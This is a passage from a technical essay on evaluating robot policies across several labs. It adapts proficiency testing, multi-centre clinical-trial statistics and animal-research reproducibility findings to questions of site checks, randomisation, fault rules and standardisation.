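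The plot is useful even with fewer rollouts, because luck rarely affects two separate sets of rollouts in the same way. With 25 rollouts per policy, a site with no fault would measure a given policy's success rate at least 18 points too low in about 3% of rounds, but would do so for both policies in only about 0.1% of rounds.

If all the sites lie along a rising line, their errors are mostly general shifts. When the sites all used the same method, ISO treats this pattern as a possible sign that the method is not specific enough. The organisers might find, for instance, that the instructions don't specify how firmly to fix the surface the objects start on, and then correct the instructions for every site.

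A control chart tracks one site over time by plotting its z-score from each round. ISO's usual rules call for an investigation after one score beyond 3, two out of three successive scores beyond 2, or six scores in a row on the same side of zero. Scores of −0.6, −0.9, −0.7, −1.1, −1.3 and −1.2 would each be acceptable alone, but together they trigger the third rule. The cause might be a gripper pad wearing smooth. Six scores from a site with no shift would all have the same sign about 3% of the time, so the third rule produces some false alarms.

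With quarterly rounds, the third rule takes a year and a half to detect a small drift. Monthly rounds would shorten this to six months, and sites could run a few reference rollouts every week between rounds. According to the 2005 edition of ISO 13528, a single satisfactory result is valid only for the time of the test, but a history of satisfactory results from a laboratory with a quality system can support a claim of reliability.

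### Whether the test measures quality or likeness

The main difficulty with this scheme is that a reference policy may do well only at sites that resemble the one where its developers tuned it. In the SPACE experiment, a policy succeeded in 98% of rollouts on the arm used for its training data and 18% on a second arm of the same model. If 98% were the assigned value and σ were 10 points, the second arm would have a z-score of −8, although Lee and colleagues did not report that it was faulty. With their adapter, the success rates were 96% and 84%, so the second arm would have passed with a z-score of −1.2 if the adapted policy had been the reference.

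A reference policy is useful only if a site's faults affect it in much the same way as they affect the policies the site will go on to evaluate. Chemists have a similar requirement for reference materials. They call a material commutable if it behaves like the samples that laboratories normally test, whichever method they use. ISO notes that manufacturers often process certified materials heavily to keep them stable, which may make them less commutable. A pure substance added to a natural material is also often easier to extract than the same substance occurring there naturally, so a laboratory that does well with such a sample may do worse with real ones.

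Likeness is the right thing to measure if a benchmark tells every site to copy one station, because a site that differs from that station has failed to follow the instructions. But if the benchmark is meant to cover a variety of labs, suspending the sites that score badly would remove that variety. The remaining sites would agree better with one another, and new policies similar to the reference policies would have an advantage.

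Organisers can partly address this by using reference policies from several labs, with different cameras, arms and types of command in their training data. A site that scores near −2 with all four policies probably has a general problem. A site that scores −3 with one policy and near zero with the other three may just differ from that policy's home station. Organisers should leave out a policy's results at its home site when they calculate the assigned value. The policies also need to differ in substance. If all four are versions of π0.5, they may share its sensitivity to wrist camera position, and a shift that looks general on the Youden plot may not affect other models.

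Scripted motions test a site without using a learned policy. The organisers send a fixed series of commands, and each site measures how far the gripper strays from the intended path. Lee and colleagues' replay test, described earlier, showed a large difference between two arms this way. Measuring a distance takes far fewer repetitions than counting successes. If σ for the path error is 5 mm and repeated replays on the same arm have a standard deviation of 2 mm, the rule that requires 256 policy rollouts requires only two replays. However, a replay doesn't test the cameras, the lighting or the operator's judgement.

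Sites can also measure camera positions, joint zeros, brightness, delay, table height and grip force directly. These measurements take little effort and often show what needs repair, but they catch only faults that somebody has thought to check for. Kress-Gazit and colleagues never identified what had changed when their shirt-folding policy stopped working after staff reorganised the lab. In that situation, a site could pass every physical check, and only rollouts would reveal the problem.

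Together, these checks make a low score easier to interpret. If a site fails the replay test and all four policies do badly, the organisers should check the arm first. If it passes the replay test and the physical measurements but all four policies still do badly, they should look at scene preparation and scoring. If it passes every check and only one policy does badly, they have little reason to suspend the site.

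### Collusion and special care

Laboratories under pressure to pass may copy each other's results or treat the test items with unusual care. Medical laboratories often have to declare that they used their regular staff and procedures, did not discuss the results with other laboratories, and tested each sample as many times as they would test a patient's. *Collusion and Falsification in PT* (Whetton, 2023) lists these declarations and reports that nobody has precise figures for how common cheating is. The opinions it collects range from "extremely rare occurrence" to "we have concerns". At a workshop of Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, some participants said they had personal experience of collusion or falsification. These accounts justify precautions, but they don't show how much cheating distorts results.

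If a site runs 25 rollouts three times and submits only the best result, its reported success rate will be about 8 points too high on average. A site that knows the assigned value can instead submit whichever result is closest to it. ISO's 2005 edition therefore has organisers keep the value secret until all the results are in. Automatic video upload also makes it harder to discard a bad session.

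A subtler form of special care is to adjust the station until the reference policy does well. Suppose an arm moves slightly too little and the operator compensates by shifting the camera. The reference policy may recover, while a policy that relies less on that camera gets worse. Operators should therefore set up the station from physical measurements and not adjust it once the reference rollouts begin.

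Matching results are weak evidence of copying. Whetton describes a scheme with 601 laboratories in which the results are so coarse that many will be identical by chance. Success counts are even coarser. Two sites that don't copy, and each run 25 rollouts of a policy with a 64% success rate, will report the same count about 12% of the time. The order of successes and failures is better evidence than the count, and the videos are better evidence than both.

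Organisers can make copying easier to detect by giving different sites different items. In one design that Whetton describes, some laboratories get sample A and others get B or C, without knowing which. A robot scheme could use several versions of a policy saved at different stages of training, but the versions need to differ enough for a copied result to stand out. If two versions have success rates of 59% and 69% and σ is 10 points, a site that copies a result for the other version will be off by only 1σ and pass. With success rates of 49% and 79%, it would be off by 3σ and get an action signal.

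In a blind test, the laboratory doesn't know it is being tested, so it has no reason to take special care. Whetton considers blind tests impractical for routine use because of the logistics. They should be much easier in robotics. A hospital laboratory has to receive a convincing sample from a fictitious patient, whereas benchmark organisers can put a reference policy in a site's normal queue under a random name. The site's usual operators then run it under the same conditions as their other work. Operators may come to recognise a reference policy by how it moves, so the organisers would have to replace the policies from time to time. Running the policy on the organisers' server would also keep sites from identifying it by its file.

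## Comparing policies with the statistics of multi-site clinical trials

Two sites can both pass a proficiency test and still measure different success rates for the same policy. Comparing two policies therefore requires a method that stays valid when the sites differ. Medical researchers have the same problem with hospitals and handle it by giving both treatments at every hospital.

CRASH-2, a trial of the drug tranexamic acid in injured patients, recruited 20,211 people at 274 hospitals in 40 countries. Edgar, Roberts and Sharples reanalysed its results in *Including random centre effects in design, analysis and presentation of multi-centre trials* (2021). After they adjusted for the patients' condition, the odds of death at most hospitals still ranged from 0.29 to 3.5 times the average for the country. But patients were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, so a hospital's staff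 and equipment affected both groups alike. The death rate was 14.5% with the drug and 16.0% without it, and Edgar and colleagues estimated zero variation in the drug's effect between hospitals. They couldn't rule out small differences, because half of the hospitals recruited 22 patients or fewer.

### Randomising policies within each site

The robot equivalent of assigning treatments at random is to choose at random which policy runs next at a station. ICH E9, a 1998 international guideline for drug trials, describes the usual procedure, in which a central office draws up a separate random list for each hospital, usually in blocks. With two policies, a block of four would contain two runs of each, so the order might be A, B, B, A in one block and B, B, A, A in the next.

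If one operator runs the whole block at one station on one day, the site, station and operator effects cancel when the policies are compared, and so do most changes over time. Suppose a camera slips at noon and lowers every policy's success rate by 10 points. If a lab ran policy A all morning and policy B all afternoon, A would have a false lead of 10 points. With 20 rollouts of each policy in blocks of four, the expected false lead would be at most 1 point.

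Assignments in short blocks are easy to predict. In a block of four, an operator who recognises the policies can always work out the last assignment, and the last two if the first two were the same. On average, a third of the assignments are predictable. The FDA therefore advises keeping the block length from the staff, or mixing blocks of different lengths at random. It also advises against assigning a treatment until the patient is definitely enrolled in the trial. At a robot site, software would pick the policy after the operator has confirmed the scene, as in the comparative protocol of Yakefu and colleagues.

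A station can also test both policies from the same starting point, whereas most patients can't try two treatments that way. This resembles a crossover trial, in which each patient gets both treatments in random order. Crossover trials need fewer patients, but the first treatment may still be acting when the second begins. The FDA calls this carryover and advises a long enough break, or washout, between treatments.

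Resetting the robot and scene between policies serves the same purpose as the washout period between treatments in a crossover trial. The reset is incomplete if the first policy has dented the box or heated the motors. In the simplest crossover design, with two treatments and two periods, the data can't separate this kind of carryover from a treatment effect that changes between periods. Inspecting the objects before every rollout is therefore much safer than trying to correct for damage in the analysis.

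### Why pooled totals mislead

In this invented example, an easy site and a hard site each ran 100 rollouts but divided them very unevenly between the policies.

| Site | Policy A | Policy B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 10 (80%) | 63 of 90 (70%) | +10 |
| Hard | 36 of 90 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | +10 |
| Pooled | 44 of 100 (44%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | −22 |

Policy A leads policy B by 10 points at each site, but B leads by 22 points when the results are pooled. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. B ran mostly at the easy site and A mostly at the hard one, so the pooled gap mainly reflects the difference between the sites.

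The usual measures of uncertainty don't reveal the problem. The standard error of the pooled difference is about 7 points, so B's false lead looks highly significant. A's true lead, averaged over the two sites, has a standard error of about 10 points and doesn't look significant. If each site had run 50 rollouts of each policy with the same success rates, the pooled totals would have been 60% for A and 50% for B, which is the correct 10-point difference. The standard error of the average lead would also have fallen to 6.4 points. The uneven split would need about two and a half times as many rollouts to reach the same standard error.

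When the numbers are uneven, analysts can still compare the policies within each site and then combine the results. The Mantel-Haenszel method does this with odds ratios. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be A's successes and failures at site j, cⱼ and dⱼ those of B, and nⱼ the total number of rollouts there. The combined odds ratio is

Σ(aⱼdⱼ/nⱼ) / Σ(bⱼcⱼ/nⱼ)

In the example, this is (2.16 + 2.52)/(1.26 + 1.62), or 1.6, so A's odds of success are about 1.6 times B's. The pooled totals give an odds ratio of 0.4.

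The analysis should account for site even when every site has run both policies equally often. Senn (2004), in *Added values*, sums up the statistician Ronald Fisher's view as "As ye randomise so shall ye analyse", and observes that clinical trials rarely follow it. Kahan (2014), in *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome*, explains that randomising within centres makes the results of the two treatment groups rise and fall together from centre to centre. Ignoring centres in the analysis wrongly counts this shared variation as uncertainty about the treatment. In the balanced version of the example, ignoring the sites raises the standard error from 6.4 to 7.0 points.

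The effect of ignoring centres depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that comes from differences between centres. Kahan calculates that if a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, ignoring centres lowers that chance to about 76% when the correlation is 0.10 and to about 68% when it is 0.25. The eight sites in the invented ring trial would have a correlation of about 0.06 on the same scale, so the loss there would be small, and uneven numbers are the greater danger.

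### Centres, regions and interactions

Organisers must first define what counts as a centre, because one doctor may recruit patients at several hospitals and one hospital may have several teams. The FDA advises defining centres so that the important conditions are uniform within each one. A robot site with two rooms, each with its own lighting and staff, might therefore count as two centres. Organisers should set any rule for merging centres in the protocol, the trial's written plan, or at least before they know which patients got which treatment.

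E9 allows analysts to test the average treatment effect first, using a model that includes centres but no interaction between treatment and centre. Sohzu, Omori and Yoshimura (2001), in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Methods to Deal with the Treatment-by-Centre Interaction*, point out that this departed from the usual practice of testing for an interaction beforehand. The change makes sense because such tests rarely detect an interaction in a trial of ordinary size. In the balanced example, the standard error is 6.4 points for A's average lead but 12.8 points for the difference between its leads at the two sites. Detecting an interaction as large as the average lead would therefore take four times as many rollouts as detecting the lead itself. A non-significant interaction test is thus only weak evidence that A's lead is the same everywhere.

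The FDA advises examining each centre's results even when a treatment does better on average. It distinguishes quantitative interactions, in which the size of the effect varies between centres, from qualitative ones, in which its direction changes. Analysts who can't explain a marked quantitative interaction should recalculate the average with different weights for the centres to check whether the conclusion holds. An unexplained qualitative interaction may require further trials before anyone can predict the effect reliably. In the three-site example near the start, policy A led by 15 points at two sites and trailed by 10 at the third, so its average lead of 6.7 points would be a poor basis for recommending it to a fourth site.

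The European Medicines Agency's *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials E17* (2017) applies similar ideas to trials in several regions. It defines consistency as having no clinically relevant differences between the regions' treatment effects. This is more useful than a significance test, but someone has to decide which differences are relevant. Suppose policy A needs a more expensive computer and is worth the cost only if it leads by at least 5 points. Leads of 20 and 12 points at two sites would then be consistent for the buyer's purpose, but leads of 12 and 1 would not.

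The European Medicines Agency treats region as a stand-in for the underlying causes of differences in a drug's effect. If a drug works best in severe cases and one region has more of them, the drug will seem to work better there until analysts compare patients with equally severe disease. Results from robot sites in two countries might likewise differ only because one group mounts its cameras higher. Organisers can check this only if they recorded camera height during the study, so they need to list the likely causes beforehand.

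### A mixed-effects logistic model

A mixed-effects logistic model estimates the average difference between two policies and its variation between sites at the same time. For a rollout at site j with operator k, let p be the probability of success. Let x be ½ if policy A is running and −½ if policy B is running. The model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + βx + sⱼ + oₖ + dⱼx

The left side is the log-odds of success. On the right, α sets the overall level and β is A's average advantage over B. The terms sⱼ and oₖ are the site and operator effects, and dⱼ is the policy-by-site interaction, which changes A's advantage at site j. The model is "mixed" because α and β are fixed numbers, while each s, o and d is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. Analysts can add terms for stations, days and scenes in the same way. Edgar and colleagues fitted this kind of model to CRASH-2, with terms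 for hospitals and countries.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, A has log-odds of 0.9 and B has 0.1 at an average site with an average operator, so their success rates are 71% and 52%. At a hard site with s = −1 and no interaction, the rates fall to 48% and 29%, and A still leads by 19 points. If that site also has d = −0.6, A's advantage in log-odds shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, and the rates become 40% and 35%.

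The standard deviation of the d terms shows how well a result will carry over to other labs. If it is 0.6, B will be the better policy at about 9% of sites, even though A is clearly better on average. Published comparisons rarely report this standard deviation, but a lab choosing between two policies needs it as much as the average.

Kahan warns that two sound analyses can produce different odds ratios from the same data. A conditional model, such as the one above, compares policies within a site. A marginal model compares a rollout of A with a rollout of B from any site in the study, and its odds ratio is usually closer to 1. In the balanced version of the easy-and-hard example, the conditional odds ratio is 1.6 and the marginal odds ratio is 1.5. The lead is 10 percentage points either way, so reports should include it alongside any odds ratio.

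### Fixed or random site effects

The site terms can be fixed or random. A fixed-effects model estimates a separate number for each site, and its conclusions apply only to those sites. A random-effects model treats the sites as a sample from a larger population. The choice can change the conclusion. In the three-site example, chance played no part, so A's average lead at those three labs is exactly 6.7 points. If the three labs are a random sample of all labs and leads follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the average lead across all labs runs from −29 to +43 points.

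Fixed effects can also produce too many false positives when there are many small sites. Kahan simulated trials in which the treatments were equally good, so a test at the 5% level should find a false difference 5% of the time. With 200 patients across 100 centres, fixed-effects models found one in a median of 12.5% of trials, while random-effects models stayed close to 5%. The Mantel-Haenszel method avoided false positives but missed many real effects. With five centres, all three methods worked reasonably well.

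Another problem is that fixed-effects and Mantel-Haenszel analyses discard centres where every patient has the same outcome, because those centres' data can't give an odds ratio. Kahan reanalysed MIST2, a trial of treatments for infected fluid around the lungs, in which four of the 11 centres had no patients who needed surgery. The fixed-effects analysis discarded up to a third of the patients in a comparison, and Mantel-Haenszel up to 69%. For one comparison, the p-value ranged from 0.04 to 0.13 depending on the method. Robot studies can have the same problem, because policies often fail every trial of a hard task. Discarding sites where this happens would leave an odds ratio that describes only the sites where the task was feasible.

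Random effects also have a weakness when there are few sites. Kahan did not test them with fewer than five centres and suggests fixed effects for two or three. Edgar and colleagues recommend random effects for 20 or more centres. In Kahan's simulations with five centres, a popular safeguard, the "robust" standard error, raised the false-positive rate to about 12%.

All of these simulations assumed that the treatment effect was the same at every centre. They show that five sites can be enough to test a constant difference between two policies, but not that five sites are enough to estimate how much the difference varies. With three sites, the estimated variation could easily be zero even when the true variation is large, and the model's interval for labs in general will then be far too narrow. With only three labs, it is safer to report one policy's lead over the other at each lab and limit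 the claims to those labs.

### Weighting large and small sites

Senn (1998), in *Some controversies in planning and analysing multi-centre trials*, shows that sensible planning leads to unequal numbers of patients across centres. Different ways of averaging then give different answers, but he argues that some of these methods are unreasonable and that the problem is smaller than people suppose.

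Giving every site equal weight is a questionable choice because it can make the combined estimate less precise than the largest site's result alone. Suppose a large site runs 100 rollouts of each of two policies, a small site runs 5 of each, and all success rates are near 50%. The difference in success rate measured at the large site has a standard error of 7 points. Averaging it equally with the small site's difference raises the standard error to 16 points. Weighting the sites by number of rollouts instead gives 6.9 points, slightly better than the large site alone.

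Weighting sites by their number of rollouts is best if the true lead is the same everywhere, but misleading if it isn't. Suppose policy A leads by 12 points at a lab with 1,000 rollouts and trails by 4 points at each of nine labs with 50. Weighting by rollout gives A a 7-point lead, which mostly reflects the one large lab. Weighting the labs equally puts A behind by 2.4 points, its average result across the ten labs.

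Random-effects models give sites weights between those from weighting by rollout and those from equal weighting. In the example where one site ran 100 rollouts of each policy and the other ran 5, the larger site gets 88% of the weight if one policy's true lead over the other varies between sites with a standard deviation of 10 points. It would get 95% under weighting by rollout and 50% under equal weighting.

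Organisers of robot evaluations can avoid most of this difficulty. A hospital can enrol only the patients who arrive, whereas a robot site can run as many rollouts as its staff have time for. The FDA advises against very small centres and large differences in size, because the various averages stay close together when centres are similar in size. The European Medicines Agency similarly advises that no single region should dominate a trial. A benchmark could set the same quota for every site and stop each site when it reaches the quota.

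### Treating operators like surgeons

Surgical trials have to account for differences between surgeons as well as between hospitals, because patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar outcomes. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation. Kahan cites a review of ten surgical trials in which 44% of 198 outcomes had an intraclass correlation above 0.05. In primary care, the median was 0.01. Robot operators set up the scene, decide when to stop and often judge the result, so their influence on outcomes is probably closer to a surgeon's than to that of a nurse who hands out tablets.

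Clustering does most harm when each surgeon performs only one of the operations, because a good surgeon then looks like a good operation. If each operator runs m rollouts of a single policy and the intraclass correlation is ρ, the variance of that policy's success rate is larger than for independent rollouts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose four operators run 50 rollouts each, two of them on policy A and two on policy B, and ρ is 0.05. The factor is 3.45, so the 200 rollouts provide as much information as 58 independent ones. The review *Clustering by Health Professionals in Individually Randomised Controlled Trials* recommends enlarging the sample or adjusting for clustering in the analysis. But with two operators per policy, no adjustment can reliably separate the operators' effects from the policies' effects. This is another reason for every operator to run both policies equally often.

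Surgeons also improve with practice, and Edgar and colleagues note that outcomes in trials of complex operations can change during the trial. Even in CRASH-2, where the treatment was a single dose, death rates varied somewhat between six-month periods, although the drug's effect did not. Robot operators learn to place objects more accurately and to recognise a robot in trouble. Randomised blocks spread this general improvement evenly over the policies.

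Blocks don't help when an operator has more experience with one policy than another. Someone who has worked with A for months may know that it often pauses before recovering and let it continue, but stop B during a similar pause. Fixed time limits and practice rollouts with every policy would reduce this advantage. Analysts can also add a term to the model for how many rollouts the operator has already run with that policy.

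Some surgical trials use expertise-based allocation, in which patients are randomly assigned to surgeons who each perform only the operation they know best. This prevents a new operation from looking bad because surgeons are still learning it. A robot evaluation could similarly send each scene at random to one of several teams, each running a policy it has set up itself. That could be fair for policies that need careful tuning of the controller or the timing of commands. However, the results would describe policies together with their teams, and each policy would need several teams. For a policy that needs little setup, the team's expertise matters less, and ordinary randomisation within operators is better.

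### Rules for faults and safety stops

Some rollouts end abnormally because a motor fails, the network drops out, or an operator stops the arm before it breaks something. Similarly, patients in drug trials may switch treatments or die of other causes. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), calls these intercurrent events and requires researchers to decide in advance how they count. *Choosing Estimands in Clinical Trials* (2019) recounts that statisticians earlier concentrated on missing data and later considered all events after randomisation that affect what a trial measures.

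The decision is part of the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. An estimand also specifies the treatments, the population, the outcome and how the outcome is summarised. For a robot study, it could be the difference between two policies' rates of placing a cup on a coaster within 60 seconds, over a stated set of scenes, with each site weighted equally. Safety stops would count as failures, and any trial interrupted by a power cut would be repeated. ICH describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events, and the table gives a robot version of each.

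| Strategy | Rule for an interrupted rollout | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Free the arm, continue and score the final outcome | How often does the task get done with ordinary human help? |
| Composite | Count a failure | How often does the policy finish without an interruption? |
| Hypothetical | Repair the robot and repeat the rollout | How often would the policy succeed if the hardware never failed? |
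| While on treatment | Score the progress before the interruption | How far does the policy get before an interruption? |
| Principal stratum | Use only scenes where neither policy would cause an interruption | Which policy is better on scenes that are safe for both? |

Yakefu and colleagues use a hypothetical strategy for hardware failures, revoking the running evaluation and resuming the job after maintenance. This matters most for their ARX-5 and Aloha robots, which are cheaper than the others and fail much more often. Nguyen and colleagues use a composite strategy for safety stops, which they count as failures.

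The two rules can rank policies differently. Suppose a motor fails in 10 of policy A's 100 rollouts, and A succeeds in 72 of the other 90. Policy B has no motor failures and succeeds in 76 of 100. If interrupted rollouts count as failures, A scores 72% and ranks below B. If the lab repeats them after repair, A scores about 80% and ranks above B. The 80% figure is fair if the motors failed because they were old, but the 72% figure is fairer if A broke them by pushing too hard, because anyone who uses A will have the same breakdowns.

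Labs need separate rules for different causes of interrupted rollouts. A power cut has nothing to do with the policy, so repeating the rollout is reasonable. A collision that the policy caused should count as a failure. Many motor faults will be hard to classify, so someone who doesn't know which policy was running should classify them from the logs and video.

Nguyen and colleagues also apply the composite strategy to rollouts that never took place, such as those remaining when operators ended tests after one rollout of LingBot-VLA v2 and nine of GR00T N1.7. They report both success rates as 0.0% with a standard error of 0.0. But by the Wilson interval, no successes in one rollout is compatible with a true success rate of up to 79%, while no successes in 25 would limit it to about 13%. The FDA advises that data records distinguish missing values from zeros. Nguyen and colleagues do mark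 the two results with a footnote and elsewhere call them "truncated evaluations".

Their rule is defensible as a way to estimate how many of 25 planned jobs would get done if the user withdrew a policy after dangerous behaviour, but the result depends on how many jobs the user planned. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts and behaves dangerously in 2%, and the benchmark ends the test at the first dangerous rollout. The policy's expected score is 71% with 25 planned rollouts and 39% with 100. Two sites with different quotas would therefore get different expected scores for the same policy, even if their robots were identical. A benchmark could avoid this by separately reporting the success rate in completed rollouts and the rate of safety stops.

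A sensitivity analysis shows how much a conclusion depends on such a rule. On the two-armed robot, LingBot averaged 30.4% over five tasks, but it would have averaged 49.6%, level with the third-placed MolmoAct2, if all 24 of its missing rollouts had succeeded. GR00T's average would have risen from 20.0% to 32.8% if its 16 missing rollouts had succeeded. The scoring rule therefore can't have changed the order of the top three policies, but the order of the bottom two is less certain. These are extreme assumptions, since a policy that has just endangered the robot is unlikely to succeed every time afterwards.

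ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, a summary of the addendum for drug companies, states that researchers should report the number and timing of each kind of intercurrent event in each treatment group, and record any change to the estimand as a protocol amendment. Reporting the number and timing of these events for each policy at each site would show whether one lab stops robots far more readily than the others.

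### Registration and central monitoring

Rules like these are useful only if nobody can change them after seeing the results. Clinical researchers register a trial publicly before it starts. A registration for a robot evaluation would include checksums of the policies, the sites and stations, the number of rollouts, the success criteria, the rules for faults and exclusions, and the main analysis. Kahan warns against using the data to choose the statistical model, for example by dropping the centre effects when they are not statistically significant, because this can bias the results.

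Registration also guards against selective reporting. Gläßer and colleagues argue that their shelf benchmark needs a central service to prevent it. Their website generates the random scenes and records them along with the reported outcomes. If a lab requests 30 scenes and reports results for 22, anyone can see that eight are missing. The records don't show whether the lab ran those eight, so a registered deadline and a rule that counts unexplained missing results as failures would strengthen the system.

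A plan also needs to state when analysts may look at the results. If organisers test for a difference after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as one test is significant at the 5% level, they will find a false difference between equally good policies about 14% of the time. The FDA requires the protocol to describe such interim analyses and their stopping rules.

Organisers can still monitor data quality throughout the study. The FDA separates this monitoring from interim analysis because it doesn't reveal which treatment is ahead, so it doesn't raise the risk of a false positive. The European Medicines Agency recommends central monitoring to find sites with unusual amounts of missing data or unusual reporting of side effects. For robots, a central team could track each site's resets, safety stops, repeated rollouts and overall success rate without seeing policy names. If one site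 repeats 15% of its rollouts for "hardware faults" and the others repeat 2%, the team should call that site before the study ends.

### Where the analogy with patients fails

In some respects, robots are easier to study than patients. A lab can run a policy that it expects to fail, repeat the same scene 20 times, and redo a spoiled session. Researchers can't ethically give patients a treatment that they know is worse, and no patient can have the same injury twice.

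A thousand rollouts may come from one robot arm and ten starting scenes, which makes them more like repeated measurements of a few patients than data from a thousand different patients. An analysis that treats the rollouts as independent will usually give too narrow a confidence interval for any claim about other arms or scenes.

The treatments also differ. Tranexamic acid acts on blood clots in much the same way everywhere, which makes the constant effect in CRASH-2 plausible. A policy acts through a particular camera and arm, and policies can respond very differently to the same small change in either. Edgar and colleagues caution that their finding may not apply to complex treatments such as surgery, where delivery depends on the provider. Researchers should expect policy-by-site interactions in robot studies, and a model that omits them needs more justification than it would in a drug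 trial.

A drug also stays the same for years, while developers replace policies within months. Researchers can freeze a copy of a policy for the length of a study, but few people may still use that policy when the results come out. The commercial AI models in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark are harder to freeze because they run on their providers' computers. The benchmark lists the model names and the months of access, but a provider could change a model partway through without the operators noticing.

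Finally, drug researchers can usually describe the patients they want to help and count them. Nobody has a comparable list of robot sites or of the tasks people will want done. The labs in a study are volunteers that can afford the right robot arm and spare the staff. A random-effects model treats them as a random sample of all labs, but its interval applies to labs similar to those that volunteered.

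## Choosing what to standardise and how many sites and rollouts to use

Organisers of a multi-site evaluation must decide which conditions to keep the same at every site and how to divide a limited number of rollouts between sites and scenes. If every lab uses the same table, lamps and starting scenes, results vary less, so a small study can detect a difference between policies. But that difference may exist only in that setup. Researchers who test genes and drugs on mice have argued about this trade-off for more than 25 years, and some of their experiments measure it directly.

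### Identical or varied conditions

In *Genetics of mouse behavior* (Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek, 1999), three laboratories tested the same strains of mice at the same time on six behaviours. They matched the apparatus, the test procedures and many features of the surroundings. The strains differed markedly in every behaviour, but the results also differed systematically between laboratories. In some tests, the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory. If we treat strains as policies, the study found both site effects and policy-by-site interactions despite strict matching.

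The direction of a difference can also change between laboratories. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (Richter, Garner and colleagues, 2011) compared two mouse strains in several European laboratories. In a raised maze, one strain made more stretched postures than the other in Giessen and fewer in Munich, and the strains did not differ in Münster, Zürich or Utrecht. For most behaviours, though, the laboratory changed only the size of the difference.

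The animal-welfare researcher Hanno Würbel concluded that strict standardisation can make results less reproducible, and in 2000 he called the opposite belief the "standardisation fallacy". *Reproducibility of animal research in light of biological variation* (Voelkl, Altman and colleagues, 2020), which Würbel co-wrote, argues that laboratories can't match everything because their staff and their animals' microbes will always differ. Each laboratory therefore standardises to its own local conditions, and the more strictly it does so, the narrower the range of conditions its result applies to. Similarly, a robot lab that never changes its lamps or table can measure one policy's lead over another very precisely without learning whether that lead exists anywhere else.

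Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, tested the argument by simulation. They took 50 published studies of whether cooling reduces brain damage after a stroke in rodents, and treated the average reduction of 47.8% as the true effect. They then simulated new studies, each with 24 animals in total, drawn from the results of one to four laboratories. The 95% interval contained the true effect in only 48% of single-laboratory studies, compared with 73%, 83% and 87% of studies with two, three and four laboratories. The pattern also appeared for 12 other treatments.

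Adding animals to a single-laboratory study made its interval less likely to contain the true effect. The same arithmetic applies to robots. Suppose policy A's lead over policy B varies between sites with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and both policies succeed about half the time. If a 95% interval is calculated from one site and accounts only for chance variation between rollouts, it will contain the average lead across sites about 89% of the time with 25 rollouts of each policy. That falls to 62% with 200 rollouts of each and 41% with 600. The extra rollouts narrow the interval around that site's own lead, which may be far from the average.

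The percentages from the stroke simulations don't apply to robots. The pooled studies used different procedures, strains and sometimes species, so they probably varied more than the sites in a planned study would.

Varying conditions also has drawbacks. When the simulated studies had only 12 animals, spreading the animals over three laboratories instead of one raised the share of studies that missed the real effect from 30% to 36%. And if two sites differ in their lamps, tables and cameras, nobody can tell which difference lowered a policy's score. Kress-Gazit and colleagues detected a change in their lab only because they had kept the starting layouts the same. Voelkl and colleagues (2020) concede that standardisation makes a single experiment more sensitive, and that including every kind of variation would make experiments unmanageable.

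### What to fix and what to vary

The best evidence for standardising comes from *Systematic assessment of the replicability and generalizability of preclinical findings* (Arroyo-Araujo, Voelkl and colleagues, 2022). Seven laboratories measured how far mice ran after a dose of MK-801, a drug that makes them more active. Each laboratory tested some mice by its own procedure and others by a procedure common to all seven. On a logarithmic scale of distance, the variance of the drug's effect between laboratories fell from 0.042 with local procedures to 0.006 with the common one, which reduced the standard deviation from about 0.20 to 0.08. The variance in the mice's overall activity fell from 0.054 to 0.016.

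For a third group of mice, the laboratories followed the common procedure but deliberately varied the light level and the time of day. This brought no further improvement, and the two variances were slightly higher, at 0.011 and 0.024. The experiment used one strain and a drug with a strong effect, so a common procedure may help less in other experiments. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* reports that treatment effects for two insect species still varied between laboratories after the laboratories agreed on a procedure.

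Other attempts to imitate several laboratories inside one have also failed. *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* (von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues, 2022) compared tests by one experimenter with tests by three, in each of three laboratories. Results agreed no better across laboratories when each used three experimenters, probably because experimenters differed less than laboratories did. *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, a six-laboratory study, found that the breeding site had little effect on most results, so mixing mice from several sites could not help much. A robot lab that rotates its operators or changes its lamps would still have the same arm, calibration and habits, so varying conditions within a lab is useful but doesn't replace testing in a second lab.

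Voelkl and colleagues recommend, as a compromise, keeping conditions the same within a block and varying them between blocks. This usually takes no more animals than full standardisation. In a robot block, policies A and B would run from the same scene, under the same lamps and with the same operator. The next block would change the scene, the lamps and perhaps the objects. The comparison within each block stays fair, and the study as a whole covers many conditions. To find out whether a particular condition matters, organisers would have to vary it systematically and give it its own term in the analysis, which may take more rollouts.

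Every site should use the same success criterion, time limit and rule for safety stops, because these are part of the measurement and differences in them only add error. Checks on joint zeros and command delay should also be the same, unless the benchmark is meant to measure how well policies cope with poorly maintained robots. Sites should vary and record lighting, backgrounds, objects and table height, because these will differ among the people who use a policy. RoboArena makes a similar case. Whether to standardise camera position depends on the policy. If its instructions say where to mount the camera, every site should follow them within a stated tolerance. If its developers say that it works from any angle, sites should test several.

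### Random shelf scenes in two labs

Scenes are the easiest condition to vary in a controlled way. Gläßer and colleagues propose that labs standardise the method for making scenes instead of the scenes themselves. Their benchmark uses KALLAX, an IKEA shelf unit with a three-by-four grid of compartments. Given a number called a seed, a program leaves six compartments empty and fills the others with randomly chosen doors and drawers. Labs that enter the same seed get instructions for building the same shelf. A new seed gives a shelf that no developer has seen, so nobody can tune a robot to it in advance.

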